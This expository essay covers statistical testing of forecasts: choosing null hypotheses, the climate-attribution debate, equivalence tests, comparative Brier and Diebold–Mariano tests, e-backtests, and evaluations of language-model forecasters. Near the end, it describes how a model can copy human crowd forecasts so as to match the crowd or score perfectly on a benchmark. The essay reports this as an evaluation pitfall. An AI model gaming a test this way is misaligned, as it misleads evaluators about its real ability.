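The simplest defence is that a null hypothesis is only a device for calculating probabilities, and the tester needn't believe it. This fully justifies the first step of the argument but does not justify the second. In practice, institutions do treat the null as true by default. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2006) tells people who review its data to presume that the null hypothesis, which it calls a "baseline condition", is true unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. An agency that follows this rule with very few data will always act on its starting assumption.

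Another defence is that some models deserve to be the default. Tide tables have been right for so long that no harbour master would drop them because a test on a couple of high tides was inconclusive. That is sensible, but the reason is the tables' earlier record. If a test couldn't have rejected the tables, someone who was 99% sure of them beforehand should still be 99% sure afterwards. A new model has no such record, so testing it with the same null hypothesis doesn't justify the same presumption that it is right.

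The harm each error would do can also justify the choice of null. The significance level limits only type I errors, so it makes sense to take as the null the statement whose wrongful rejection would do more harm. A planning example about cadmium in EPA (1994) uses "the mean exceeds the action level" as its null. Anyone who wants to treat the material as safe therefore has to produce the evidence, which is harder with too little data.

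Banking supervisors made the opposite choice, which protects banks with correct models. They could instead start from the hypothesis that losses exceed a bank's 1% figure on at least 2% of days. To reject this at the 5% level, a bank would need no more than one such day in 250, and a bank with a correct model would manage that only 29% of the time. With so little data, reversing the null hypothesis would catch more bad models but penalise most good ones.

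Taking "the forecaster has no skill" as the null can also assume the conclusion. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster who calls each day wet or dry is right 70% of the time. Over 20 days, rejecting the null at the 5% level takes at least 15 correct calls, and the forecaster will fall short 58% of the time. A sceptic who then says that the forecaster has no skill is concluding what the test assumed. According to the website Skeptical Science, the scientist Roy Spencer proposed that natural causes of global warming should be the null hypothesis. With too little data, that choice guarantees a result that sceptics will like, just as the correctness null guarantees one that modellers will like.

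### Who has to prove human influence on the climate?

In 2011 three climate scientists argued about which side should bear the burden of proof. Studies of what causes changes in the climate had usually taken "there is no human influence" as the null hypothesis. Kevin Trenberth, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, had said in a speech that scientists should now reverse it. The journal *WIREs Climate Change* invited him and Judith Curry, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, to write essays for and against the reversal. Curry (2011) explained in *Null hypothesis discussion thread* that neither would see the other's essay and that the same three referees would review both.

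A reader of Curry's post predicted a stalemate because neither null hypothesis was likely to be rejected to everyone's satisfaction. One side would say that nobody had proved a significant human influence, and the other would say that nobody had disproved it.

Trenberth (2011), in *Attribution of climate variations and trends to human influences and natural variability*, argued that the old null hypothesis was no longer credible, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had called the warming "unequivocal" and "very likely" due to human activities. He thought his colleagues were so anxious to avoid type I errors that they made too many type II errors. He illustrated this with a climate in which all temperatures rise by one standard deviation. Scientists who test single readings from this changed climate against the old one at the 5% level will find no significant difference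 for about 83% of them.

Trenberth's discussion of rainfall, which varies a lot naturally, shows that reversing the null hypothesis doesn't solve this problem. He acknowledged that scientists often can't reject "humans have not changed rainfall", but can't reject "rainfall has increased by 5%" either. Suppose yearly rainfall in a region has a standard deviation of 15%, and its average over 20 recent years is 3% higher than over 20 earlier years. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 12%. It contains both 0% and 5%, so neither null hypothesis can be rejected, as with the frog. Trenberth still wanted scientists to stop using the first one, because other evidence had already made it implausible.

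Curry, by contrast, argued in *Nullifying the climate null hypothesis* (2011) that a null hypothesis was not particularly useful for attribution. On her blog, she gave the example of the IPCC's claim that human greenhouse gas emissions had caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. Rejecting "humans have no influence" would not support this claim, because almost everyone already accepts that humans have some influence. The proper null hypothesis would be that these emissions caused less than half of the warming. But Curry thought it illogical for so much to depend on the difference between 49% and 51%, and she wanted scientists to debate how large the human contribution was compared with natural variability.

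Myles Allen of Oxford University, in *In defense of the traditional null hypothesis* (2011), called Trenberth's proposal misguided and Curry's "worse still", because he took her to be giving up on hypothesis tests altogether. Curry replied that she had objected only to testing a statistical null hypothesis in attribution. Allen pointed out that human influence makes some weather events more likely and others less likely, and that scientists need to find out which. He therefore argued that they should start from the hypothesis that human influence has not made the event in question more likely.

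The blog post *Null hypothesis in climate science* (2011) largely sides with Allen. Even if storms become more common overall, their tracks may shift and spare some places, as research on polar lows suggests. A failure to reject "no increase" should be read as "we don't know". The blogger thinks Trenberth should have directed more of his complaint at people who misread such results.

Allen's argument is stronger for individual weather events, where even the direction of the human effect may be in doubt, while Trenberth's is stronger for the global average temperature, where rejecting a hypothesis that the evidence has already ruled out teaches us little. They disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Trenberth wrote that the question should be what the human component is, rather than whether there is one. Curry wanted to know its relative size, and Allen suggested testing whether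 human influence had more than doubled the risk of an event. An estimate with a confidence interval would help answer all three questions.

A few years later, *Assessing Climate Change Impacts on Extreme Weather Events* (2017) returned to the dispute and argued for a Bayesian approach, which would let scientists state their earlier evidence as a prior probability that others can challenge, instead of expressing it through their choice of null hypothesis.

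### Choosing a null hypothesis

These disputes suggest some criteria for anyone who has to pick a null hypothesis:

- **It makes definite predictions.** "The chance is 70%" gives a probability for every possible count, while "the forecast is wrong" gives none.
- **The data could reject it.** The tester can check this before the events happen, by listing the possible results and their p-values. If none is below the significance level, there is no point in running the test.
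- **It is still in doubt.** Rejecting "humans have no influence on the climate" tells scientists little if they already know it is false.
- **It contradicts the claim that the tester hopes to make.** Someone who wants to say that a forecast is good should have to reject the hypothesis that it is bad.
- **Rejecting it wrongly would be the worse mistake.** The tester can limit this error however short the record is.
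- **Nobody chose it to get a particular result.** Fitzgerald recommends that independent experts, rather than the researchers themselves, decide which effects are too small to matter, and the same precaution makes sense for a null hypothesis.

The null hypothesis that a forecast is correct makes definite predictions, but it doesn't contradict the claim the forecaster hopes to make. The null that the forecast is wrong does contradict that claim, but it doesn't make definite predictions. An evaluator can avoid this problem by stating how large an error would matter and requiring the forecaster to reject the null that the error is at least that large. Until the forecaster's record is long enough for that test, the evaluator should report the forecast as undecided.

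## Can the test be turned round so that the forecast has to prove itself?

In this kind of test, called an equivalence test, the forecaster has to reject the hypothesis that the error is at least as large as a stated margin. Medical researchers have used such tests for decades, for example to show that the body absorbs about as much of a drug from a new formulation as from the old one.

### Two one-sided tests

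Take again the forecaster who gives each of 20 events a 70% chance, and suppose that an error of less than 10 percentage points would not matter to the people who use the forecasts. The forecast is then good enough if the true chance is between 60% and 80%. The evaluator goes through four steps:

1. Fix the margin, here 10 percentage points, before seeing the data.
2. Test the null hypothesis that the true chance is 60% or lower, at the 5% level.
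3. Test the null hypothesis that the true chance is 80% or higher, also at the 5% level.
4. If the data reject both, conclude that the true chance is between 60% and 80%.

A forecast that gets through the fourth step "succeeds", as distinct from merely passing the ordinary test.

A bad forecast has at most a 5% chance of success, not 10%, even though the evaluator runs two tests at the 5% level. The true chance can't be both below 60% and above 80%, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. A bad forecast succeeds only if the evaluator wrongly rejects the true one, and each test limits the chance of that error to 5%.

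Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, traces the modern form of the procedure to a 1987 paper by Schuirmann and gives a simple rule for it. The estimate has to lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside both limits. Write p for the share of events that happened and n for the number of events. The forecast then succeeds if

p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n) > 60% and p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n) < 80%.

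The two expressions on the left are the ends of an approximate 90% confidence interval. An evaluator can therefore skip the tests and check whether the whole interval lies between 60% and 80%. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% on one side.

If 14 of the 20 events happen, the frequency is exactly what the forecaster predicted. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or 10.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from 53% to 87%. The forecast still fails the test, because the interval extends below 60% and above 80%. By the exact binomial formula, at least 17 events have to happen to reject "60% or lower", and at most 12 to reject "80% or higher", so no result from 20 events can reject both.

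### How long a record does the forecaster need?

Under the same approximation, no possible record of fewer than 60 events succeeds. To have an 80% chance of success when the forecast is exactly right, the forecaster needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 180 events.

The 1.282 appears because the forecast can fail if too few or too many events happen, and each accounts for half of the 20% chance of failure. With 180 events, the forecast passes if between 119 and 134 of them happen. The table compares this with the ordinary test on the same events, which rejects the forecast at the 5% level if the count is 13 or more away from 126.

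| True chance of each event | Forecast passes the ordinary test | Forecast succeeds in the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (forecast right) | 96% | 80% |
| 65% | 71% | 41% |
| 60% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |

A success is about 15 times as likely if the forecast is right as it is if the true chance is 60%. For a pass on the same data, the ratio is less than 5. However, one correct forecaster in five fails, and so do most of those who are 5 points out, although their error is well within the margin. The evaluator would need about 560 events to give a forecaster an 80% chance of success when the true chance is 65%.

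Halving the margin quadruples the number of events needed, so a 5-point margin requires about 720 events and a 2-point margin about 4,500. A forecaster who uses many different probabilities needs a long record for each of them. If ten stated probabilities each have an independent 80% chance of passing the test, the chance that all ten pass is only 11%.

An equivalence test of the average can miss other faults. A forecaster who says 50% every morning in a town where it rains every other day will have a 90% interval from 48% to 52% after 2,000 days, and so passes the test even with a 2-point margin.

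### Growing trees

Foresters use models to predict how fast trees will grow, and they were among the first modellers to adopt equivalence tests. Robinson and Froese tried the method on a growth model, using an extensive database of field measurements. They also calculated the power of the test, so that later modellers could plan how many measurements to take.

Their kind of test compares averages, and a growth model can get the average right while getting individual trees wrong. Suppose a model predicts trunk diameters of 10, 20 and 30 centimetres for three trees, and the true figures are 14, 20 and 26. The predicted and true averages are both 20, but the model exaggerates the differences between trees. Robinson, Duursma and Marshall (2005), in *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation*, dealt with this by fitting a straight line to the observations plotted against the predictions.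 The slope should be about 1, but for these three trees it is only 0.6. A model passes their test if the data show both that its average is close enough and that the slope is close enough to 1.

They tried the test on three case studies with different modelling aims and sample sizes, and judged it better than the traditional tests in each. Their judgement depends partly on their wanting a test that a good model is more likely to pass as the data accumulate, which is not true of the traditional tests.

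Real models do fail equivalence tests. *A validation and evaluation of the Prognosis individual-tree basal area increment model* (2007) tested the model on independent data from the Forest Inventory and Analysis program, covering the region where foresters usually apply it. The tests usually validated the model's structure as a theory, but they did not validate it as a tool for prediction by the study's criteria. The model overpredicted diameter growth by 14% but volume growth by only 2%, so it might be accurate enough for someone estimating how much timber a region will produce, but it would not be for someone who needs the diameters.

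Modellers who test with few trees have a problem whichever null hypothesis they choose. A study in the library list *Natural Resources Research Articles* examined models that estimate a tree's biomass from its measurements. It found that tests on samples of 15 trees or fewer often had too little power, and wrongly accepted a model as valid 37% to 46% of the time. The study recommends sampling at least 50 trees of each species, which is enough to make an equivalence test practical.

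### Rejecting every useful model

With very large samples, the ordinary test becomes too strict. Suppose the 70% forecaster makes 2,000 forecasts and 1,340 of the events (67%) happen. The p-value is 0.3%, so the test firmly rejects the correctness null. But the 90% confidence interval runs from 65% to 69%, well inside the 10-point margin, so the forecast passes the equivalence test. The two results are consistent because the forecast is wrong by too little to matter.

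Medical researchers often meet this problem, because they check models that predict a patient's risk of death or disease on very large numbers of patients. A common check is the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts the patients by predicted risk, usually into ten groups, and calculates for each group

(observed cases − expected cases)² / (n × p × (1 − p)),

where n is the number of patients in the group and p is their average predicted risk. The test statistic is the sum over the groups. If the model is right, each group contributes about 1 on average, and the sum for ten groups of new patients exceeds 18.3 about 5% of the time. This is the test that rejected the model of low birth weight.

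To see how the number of patients affects the result, suppose a model predicts risks of 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20% for ten groups of equal size. The true risk in each group is a twentieth higher than predicted, so patients with a predicted risk of 10% have a true risk of 10.5%. Few doctors would treat a patient differently because of that difference.

| Patients | Chance that the Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejects the model |
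|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 18% |
| 50,000 | 79% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

The model is equally good in every row, but a hospital with 1,000 patients would probably report a good fit and a national register with 100,000 would almost certainly report a bad one.

For this reason, statisticians advise against treating the result as a verdict on the model. Lane says the modern practice is to use the p-value to understand the data, without rejecting the null hypothesis outright. An estimate for each group is more informative because it shows the size and direction of the error. If 21% of the 10,000 patients with a stated risk of 20% fall ill, the 90% confidence interval for their true risk is 20.3% to 21.7%. The model understates their risk by between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points, and doctors can judge whether that matters.

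Researchers who want a single test can use the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic to test for approximate fit. They calculate how large the statistic would be if the model had the smallest error they consider unacceptable, then check whether the observed statistic is clearly smaller. Suppose they would not accept true risks a tenth higher than predicted. With 100,000 patients, a model with that error would produce a statistic of about 140 on average, and one below 100 less than 5% of the time. The model in the table would typically produce about 42. That is far above 18.3, so researchers would reject perfect fit, but it is also far below 100, so they would reject the unacceptable error as well.

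### Who sets the margin?

With an equivalence test, much of the argument is about the margin rather than the data, and choosing the margin is a judgement about what the forecast is for. Suppose a forecast gives an event a 70% chance, and someone can pay $65 for a bet that returns $100 if it happens. The bet gains $5 on average if the true chance is 70%, but loses $4 if it is 61%. A 10-point margin is therefore too wide for this gambler, though it may suit someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

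A forecaster can abuse the test by choosing the margin after seeing the data. One who got 14 events out of 20 has a 90% interval from 53% to 87%, and could claim that errors of up to 17 points are harmless. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, point out that anyone who sets the margin just wide enough to contain the interval will always pass the test, whatever the truth is. For the 5% error rate to hold, the margin has to be independent of the data.

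Campbell and Gustafson quote European drug regulators who let a company tighten its margin after a study but not widen it. However, a researcher who always reports the narrowest margin the data allow will often fail to reproduce the result. The interval only just fits inside such a margin, so a second study of the same size will succeed with it only about half the time.

A margin fixed in advance can still be unreasonable. In two large trials, researchers aimed to show that the blood thinner ximelagatran was not much worse than warfarin, the standard drug. They set a margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and other blockages caused by clots, and both trials succeeded. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then judged the margin too generous. They were also worried about liver damage, and the FDA refused to approve the drug.

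The FDA has also accepted a margin that the company had not set in advance. The makers of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, failed to show that it controlled blood sugar better than another treatment, and they had not planned to show that it was about as good. But the field already had a standard margin of 0.4 percentage points on the usual blood test, and the confidence interval ruled out a disadvantage larger than 0.3. The FDA's reviewers could accept this margin because it existed before the trial, so the company could not have chosen it to fit the results.

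Most forecasters have no such standard. Fitzgerald doubts that registering margins publicly before collecting data would solve the problem, since a forecaster who wants to pass the test can register a very wide margin. An evaluator should also report the confidence interval, so that readers can apply their own margin.

### Studies that are too small

Equivalence tests often need more data than researchers have. Economists and health researchers discovered this when they tried to test one of their forecasts. They estimate a new policy's effect by comparing people it affected with people it did not. They forecast that, without the policy, the averages for the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy, so researchers check whether the two groups followed parallel trends before it began.

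Bilinski and Hatfield (2018) criticised the usual way of doing this in *Nothing to See Here?*, which they have since revised. They reviewed 51 such studies in two leading American medical journals. In about half, the researchers plotted the trends and concluded that they looked parallel. In another 35%, the researchers tested the null hypothesis that the trends were parallel and typically took a p-value above 5% as confirmation. Bilinski and Hatfield propose testing instead the null hypothesis that the difference in trends changes the estimated effect of the policy by at least a stated margin.

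A study that is large enough to detect the effect of a policy can be too small for this test. Suppose it has 75% power to detect an effect with a one-sided test at the 5% level, which means the effect is 2.32 standard errors. The researchers want to rule out a difference in trends that would account for half of the effect, or 1.16 standard errors. If they can estimate this difference about as precisely as the effect, their estimate has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below that margin, at −0.49 or lower. When the trends really are parallel, chance will put the estimate that low only 31% of the time. No estimate would let them rule out equally large differences in both directions.

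In Bilinski and Hatfield's simulations, the test's result depended heavily on the margin. They simulated 60 units, such as states or hospitals, over 25 periods, with half of the units subject to a policy in the last five. In one set of simulations, the trends were parallel and the margin was equal to the effect that the study had 80% power to detect. The one-sided test ruled out a difference in trends larger than the margin 88% of the time. When they cut the margin to a fifth of that effect, it did so 12% of the time. When the difference was in fact larger than the margin, the test wrongly ruled it out less than 5% of the time.

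They also re-examined a study of a US law that let young adults stay on a parent's health insurance until age 26. The original researchers had found no significant difference in earlier trends between the young adults and people slightly younger or older, and had estimated that the share of young adults covered through a parent rose by 7.0 percentage points. Bilinski and Hatfield took their margins from an earlier study of the same law. With a margin of 5.3 points, every kind of coverage passed the test except coverage through a parent, the one of the five that the law was meant to increase. With a margin of 2.1 points in either direction, only privately purchased individual insurance passed.

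Passing the reversed test doesn't make it safe to treat the trends as exactly parallel. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) considers this test an improvement because it guarantees power against large differences in trends, but notes that it gives no formal guarantee about the confidence interval for the policy's effect. A difference smaller than the margin can still bias the estimate. Similarly, a forecaster who passes with a 10-point margin may still be 9 points out, and anyone who uses the forecasts in a further calculation has to allow for that.

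Fitzgerald's failure rates for claims of "no effect" in economics depended mainly on the margin. They were 36% to 39% when he allowed effects of up to 0.2 standard deviations, and 61% to 63% when he allowed a correlation of up to 0.1 after adjusting for other variables. Both margins are lenient for economics, where more than a quarter of published effects are smaller than a correlation of 0.1. He stresses that general benchmarks like these are rarely right for an individual question, so his figures are more informative about the literature as a whole than about any one paper.

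Fitzgerald also asked 62 researchers what failure rate they would accept. Their median answers were 11% for the first margin and 13% for the second, but they predicted rates of 35% and 38%. To bring the failure rate down to 13%, he would have had to treat a correlation of 0.317 as practically zero, although it is larger than nearly 75% of the effects that economists publish.

A failed equivalence test does not show that the forecast is bad, so Fitzgerald recommends a procedure with a third possible result. The evaluator concludes that the error is smaller than the margin if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it, and that the error is larger if the 95% interval lies entirely outside it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With only 20 events and a 10-point margin, the evaluator can't show that the 70% forecaster's error is smaller than the margin. Using the exact binomial formula,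 the evaluator can conclude that the error is larger than 10 points if at most 7 events happen, or if all 20 do. Any count from 8 to 19 is inconclusive.

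## Is it better to test a forecast against a rival?

People who have to act on a forecast often can't wait for the hundreds of events that an equivalence test needs, and they may only want to know which of the available forecasts is best. A comparative test is designed for this and doesn't require any of them to be right. The evaluator scores each forecast and checks whether the scores differ by more than chance would explain.

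### Scoring two forecasters

The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event the probability f scores (1 − f)² if it happens and f² if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is p, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is the same for every forecaster. The first is zero only if f = p, so the Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters can't expect to gain by stating a probability they don't believe.

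Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 events a 70% chance, another gives each of them 50%, and 14 happen. When an event happens, the first forecaster scores 0.09 and the second 0.25, a difference of −0.16. When it doesn't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.25, a difference of +0.24. The average difference is

(14 × −0.16 + 6 × 0.24) / 20 = −0.04.

The Diebold–Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, divides this average by its standard error. Here the differences have a standard deviation of 0.183, so the standard error is 0.183/√20 = 0.041 and the test statistic is −0.98. The statistic must be −1.645 or lower to conclude at the 5% level that the 70% forecaster is better. Twenty events are therefore too few to show that the 70% forecast beats 50%, even when exactly 70% of them happen. If events kept happening at that rate, the statistic would reach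 −1.645 after 57 events. If the true probability is 70%, the evaluator should plan for about 130 events to have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold.

This calculation assumes the events are independent. If they came in pairs with identical outcomes, 20 events would provide only 10 independent observations, and the standard error would be √2 times as large. Nolde and Ziegel use a standard error that allows for such correlation over time.

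Scores also reward information that a calibration test can miss. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred becomes pope. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is much less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but the second set of forecasts is clearly more useful and has a better average Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

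### Two null hypotheses and three zones

Nolde and Ziegel apply comparative tests to banks. The supervisor has a standard model, the bank has an internal one, and there are two null hypotheses to choose from:

- The internal model predicts at least as well as the standard model.
- The internal model predicts at most as well as the standard model.

The bank's model fails if the data reject the null hypothesis that it is at least as good as its rival, and passes if they reject the null hypothesis that it is no better. If they reject neither, the supervisor has to investigate further. Nolde and Ziegel colour these three outcomes red, green and yellow, following a 2016 proposal by Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting.

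Suppose the standard forecaster gives each of the 20 events a 70% chance and a newcomer gives each a 50% chance. With the Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% level, the newcomer passes if 8 or fewer events happen and fails if 16 or more do. If 9 to 15 happen, the newcomer neither passes nor fails.

| True chance of each event | Newcomer fails | Undecided | Newcomer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (newcomer right) | 0.6% | 74.2% | 25.2% |
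| 60% (both equally wrong) | 5.1% | 89.3% | 5.7% |
| 70% (standard right) | 23.8% | 75.7% | 0.5% |

Suppose the supervisor tested only the first null hypothesis and treated every failure to reject it as a pass. A newcomer who said 50% when the true chance was 70% would pass 76% of the time, compared with 0.5% under the second null hypothesis. The significance level limits the chance of approving an inferior forecaster only under the second hypothesis, so a pass is a positive finding only there. With so short a record, however, even a newcomer who is exactly right passes under the second hypothesis only a quarter of the time.

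The colours resemble those of the Basel count of exceptions, but a bank with too little data to show anything ends up in the yellow zone here, whereas the Basel count usually puts it in the green.

A bank states a loss figure rather than a probability, so its forecasts need a different score. A common choice is a daily penalty equal to 1% of the stated figure, plus the amount by which any loss exceeds that figure. Raising the figure by a dollar adds one cent to the penalty every day and removes a dollar on each day when the loss exceeds the figure. The two effects balance when losses exceed the figure on 1% of days, which is the intended rate.

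Suppose the standard model's figure is $10 million on every day of a 250-day year, while the internal model's figure is $6 million on 225 calm days and $20 million on 25 turbulent ones.

| | Standard model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 2 | 2 |
| Losses on those days | $14 million, $18 million | $7 million, $8 million |
| 1% of the stated figures, whole year | $25.0 million | $18.5 million |
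| Losses above the stated figures | $12.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Total score | $37.0 million | $21.5 million |

Both models have two exceptions, so a supervisor who only counted exceptions would treat them alike. The internal model, which predicted the turbulent days, has the better score. If the daily differences are independent, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is −1.71, and the internal model narrowly passes. However, two days of heavy losses account for $11.8 million of the $15.5 million gap, so the normal approximation isn't very trustworthy.

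### Betting against a forecast

Supervisors receive results daily and want to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but an ordinary test doesn't allow this. Someone who runs a two-sided 5% test at five evenly spaced times and stops at the first rejection will wrongly reject a true null hypothesis about 14% of the time.

In *Standard and comparative e-backtests for general risk measures*, Jiao, Wang and Zhao (2025) avoid the problem by treating the test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis, on terms that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. The gambler's wealth at any time is called an e-value, and a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis.

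Take the null hypothesis that the 70% forecaster predicts no better than the 50% forecaster. After each event the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ × (score of the 50% forecaster − score of the 70% forecaster),

where λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 1, this is 1.16 if the event happens and 0.76 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 60%, the two forecasters are equally good and the bet is fair, since 0.6 × 1.16 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 1. At any lower chance the gambler loses money on average.

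If 14 of the 20 events happen, the $1 becomes 1.16^14 × 0.76^6 = $1.54, which is weak evidence that the 70% forecaster is better. At the same rate, it would take about 140 events to reach $20, when a test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, a gambler who stops on reaching $20 will have no more than $1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the supervisor checks.

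Jiao and colleagues' method doesn't require the supervisor to know the distribution of losses, although the losses must have a known upper limit so that the gambler can't end up in debt. The gambler may also change λ based on past results. A poor choice of λ reduces the test's power without affecting its validity.

Jiao and colleagues state both null hypotheses more strictly than Nolde and Ziegel do. Under each, one model predicts at least as well as the other in every period, given what was known beforehand. A bank's model that is better in calm markets and worse in a crisis violates both hypotheses, so enough data can reject both. When that happens, they check which of the two bets reached the higher peak, or which reached the threshold first. This gives the supervisor a clear answer more often, but the 5% guarantee covers only the rejection of each null hypothesis, not this comparison.

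They tried the method on simulated losses over 5,000 days, comparing ten ways of forecasting risk. A forecasting method that wrongly assumed a normal distribution lost to nearly all its rivals in most of the comparisons, as it should. They also report that their tests were conclusive in many cases where earlier comparative tests were not. However, their main charts reject a hypothesis once the gambler's wealth reaches $2, which guarantees only that a true hypothesis is rejected at most half the time. They describe $2 as an early warning and look for $5 or $10 as substantial evidence.

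### Choosing the rival

A forecaster can win a comparative test because the opponent is weak. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.19 over a long record. Forecasting 50% every day scores 0.25 and forecasting 30% every day scores 0.21, so the forecaster beats both. But suppose a wet day follows another wet day 60% of the time, and therefore follows a dry day 17% of the time. Someone who used only the previous day's weather, forecasting 60% after a wet day and 17% after a dry day, would score 0.17 and beat the forecaster.

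Simple rival forecasts are sometimes hard to beat. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a series of official forecasts that the growth of solar power was about to level off, while installations kept growing at the same rate. A rival that repeated the previous year's growth rate would have done better each time. If an evaluator had compared two of the official forecasts only with each other, the better one would still have been badly wrong.

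The choice of events and scoring rule matters as much as the choice of rival. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions whose answers are as uncertain as a coin flip and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin-flip questions has an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows only that each rare event has a 5% chance, but cuts the score on the coin-flip questions from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 and wins. Someone buying disaster insurance would still be better off with the first forecaster.

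Proper scoring rules can disagree about which of two forecasts is better. Nolde and Ziegel note that, in one set of real examples, almost no forecast beat its rival under every suitable score. An evaluator should therefore choose the score, the events and the rival before seeing the results, just as the margin of an equivalence test should be chosen in advance.

### Do language models forecast as well as people?

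A comparative test can also lead to the mistake it was meant to avoid. If the null hypothesis is that the two forecasters are equally good and the data don't reject it, the evaluator may announce that they are.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared the combined forecasts of 12 language models with those of 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. But with 31 questions, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power only if the average gap in scores is at least about half the standard deviation of the differences. If that standard deviation were 0.15, the gap would have to be about 0.075. Someone who says 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. A crowd with a respectable score of 0.18 would be only 0.07 better, so the test would often miss the difference.

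The study also included an exploratory equivalence test. The model crowd and the human crowd were equivalent within a margin of a "medium" effect, which by convention is half a standard deviation. Unlike the absence of a significant difference, this result is evidence that the two crowds were similar. But if the standard deviation were again 0.15, the margin would be 0.075, which is wide enough for the respectable crowd and the person who always says 50% to count as equivalent. The models in the study are long obsolete, but the same reasoning would be just as weak with newer ones.

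Paleka and colleagues list further reasons why early comparisons with people were hard to trust. The most direct is that a model can find and copy human forecasts, because many test questions come from prediction sites where people have already posted probabilities. A model that does this will match the human crowd without any forecasting ability of its own. ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems, uses the human crowd's forecast as its standard for questions that have no answer yet, so a model that copies the crowd can get a perfect result on them.

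Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much a model improves on the crowd, and even giving it the crowd's forecasts to start from. In Nolde and Ziegel's terms, this changes the null hypothesis from "the model is at least as good as the crowd" to "the model is at most as good as the crowd". If a model only copies the crowd's forecasts, the test will reject this new null hypothesis only by chance.

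Researchers also often test models on events that have already happened, to avoid waiting, and the answers can leak:

- **The question gives the answer away.** A 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 can have a known answer in 2025 only if she did not. In one set of test questions, at least 3.8% had been settled early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.
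- **The search engine knows the future.** A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.
- **The model knows more than its makers state.** A version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November, once the researchers told it that its cut-off was later. They admit that it may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a visit.

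Another problem is that one event can decide many questions. Suppose the answers to 100 questions about next year's politics all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and scores 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if that side were certain to win, scoring either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The gambler's expected score is twice as bad, but the gambler comes first half the time. When that happens, an evaluator who treats the 100 questions as independent will find overwhelming evidence for the gambler, although a single event decided them all. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods.

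They acknowledge having no proof that removing these faults would make the models' results worse. The faults only mean that a reported tie with human forecasters could have other explanations.

### Two curves through the same points

Two forecasts can both fit the past well and disagree completely about the future. This happened in 2026 with a much-discussed chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates a model by its "time horizon", the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

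Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, the latest released in November 2025. Such a curve grows exponentially at first, then slows and levels off. They placed its inflection point, where growth is fastest, on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

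Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, even though the S-curve seems to win clearly. They scored both curves on the data used to fit them, and the S-curve has three adjustable numbers while the exponential has two. They also fitted their curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR had minimised errors in its logarithm. This choice can reverse the result. Suppose the true horizons of two models are 2 and 137 minutes. One curve gives 4 and 137, and another gives 2 and 120. The squared errors add up to 4 for the first curve and 289 for the second when measured in minutes, but to 1 and 0.04 when measured in doublings.

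METR rejected S-curves partly because it saw no sign of a slowdown. But failing to reject steady exponential growth is weak evidence against an S-curve, because the two look alike at first. At a twentieth of its final height, an S-curve is only 5% below the exponential it started from, and at a fifth it is 20% below. METR's stronger argument is that when the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

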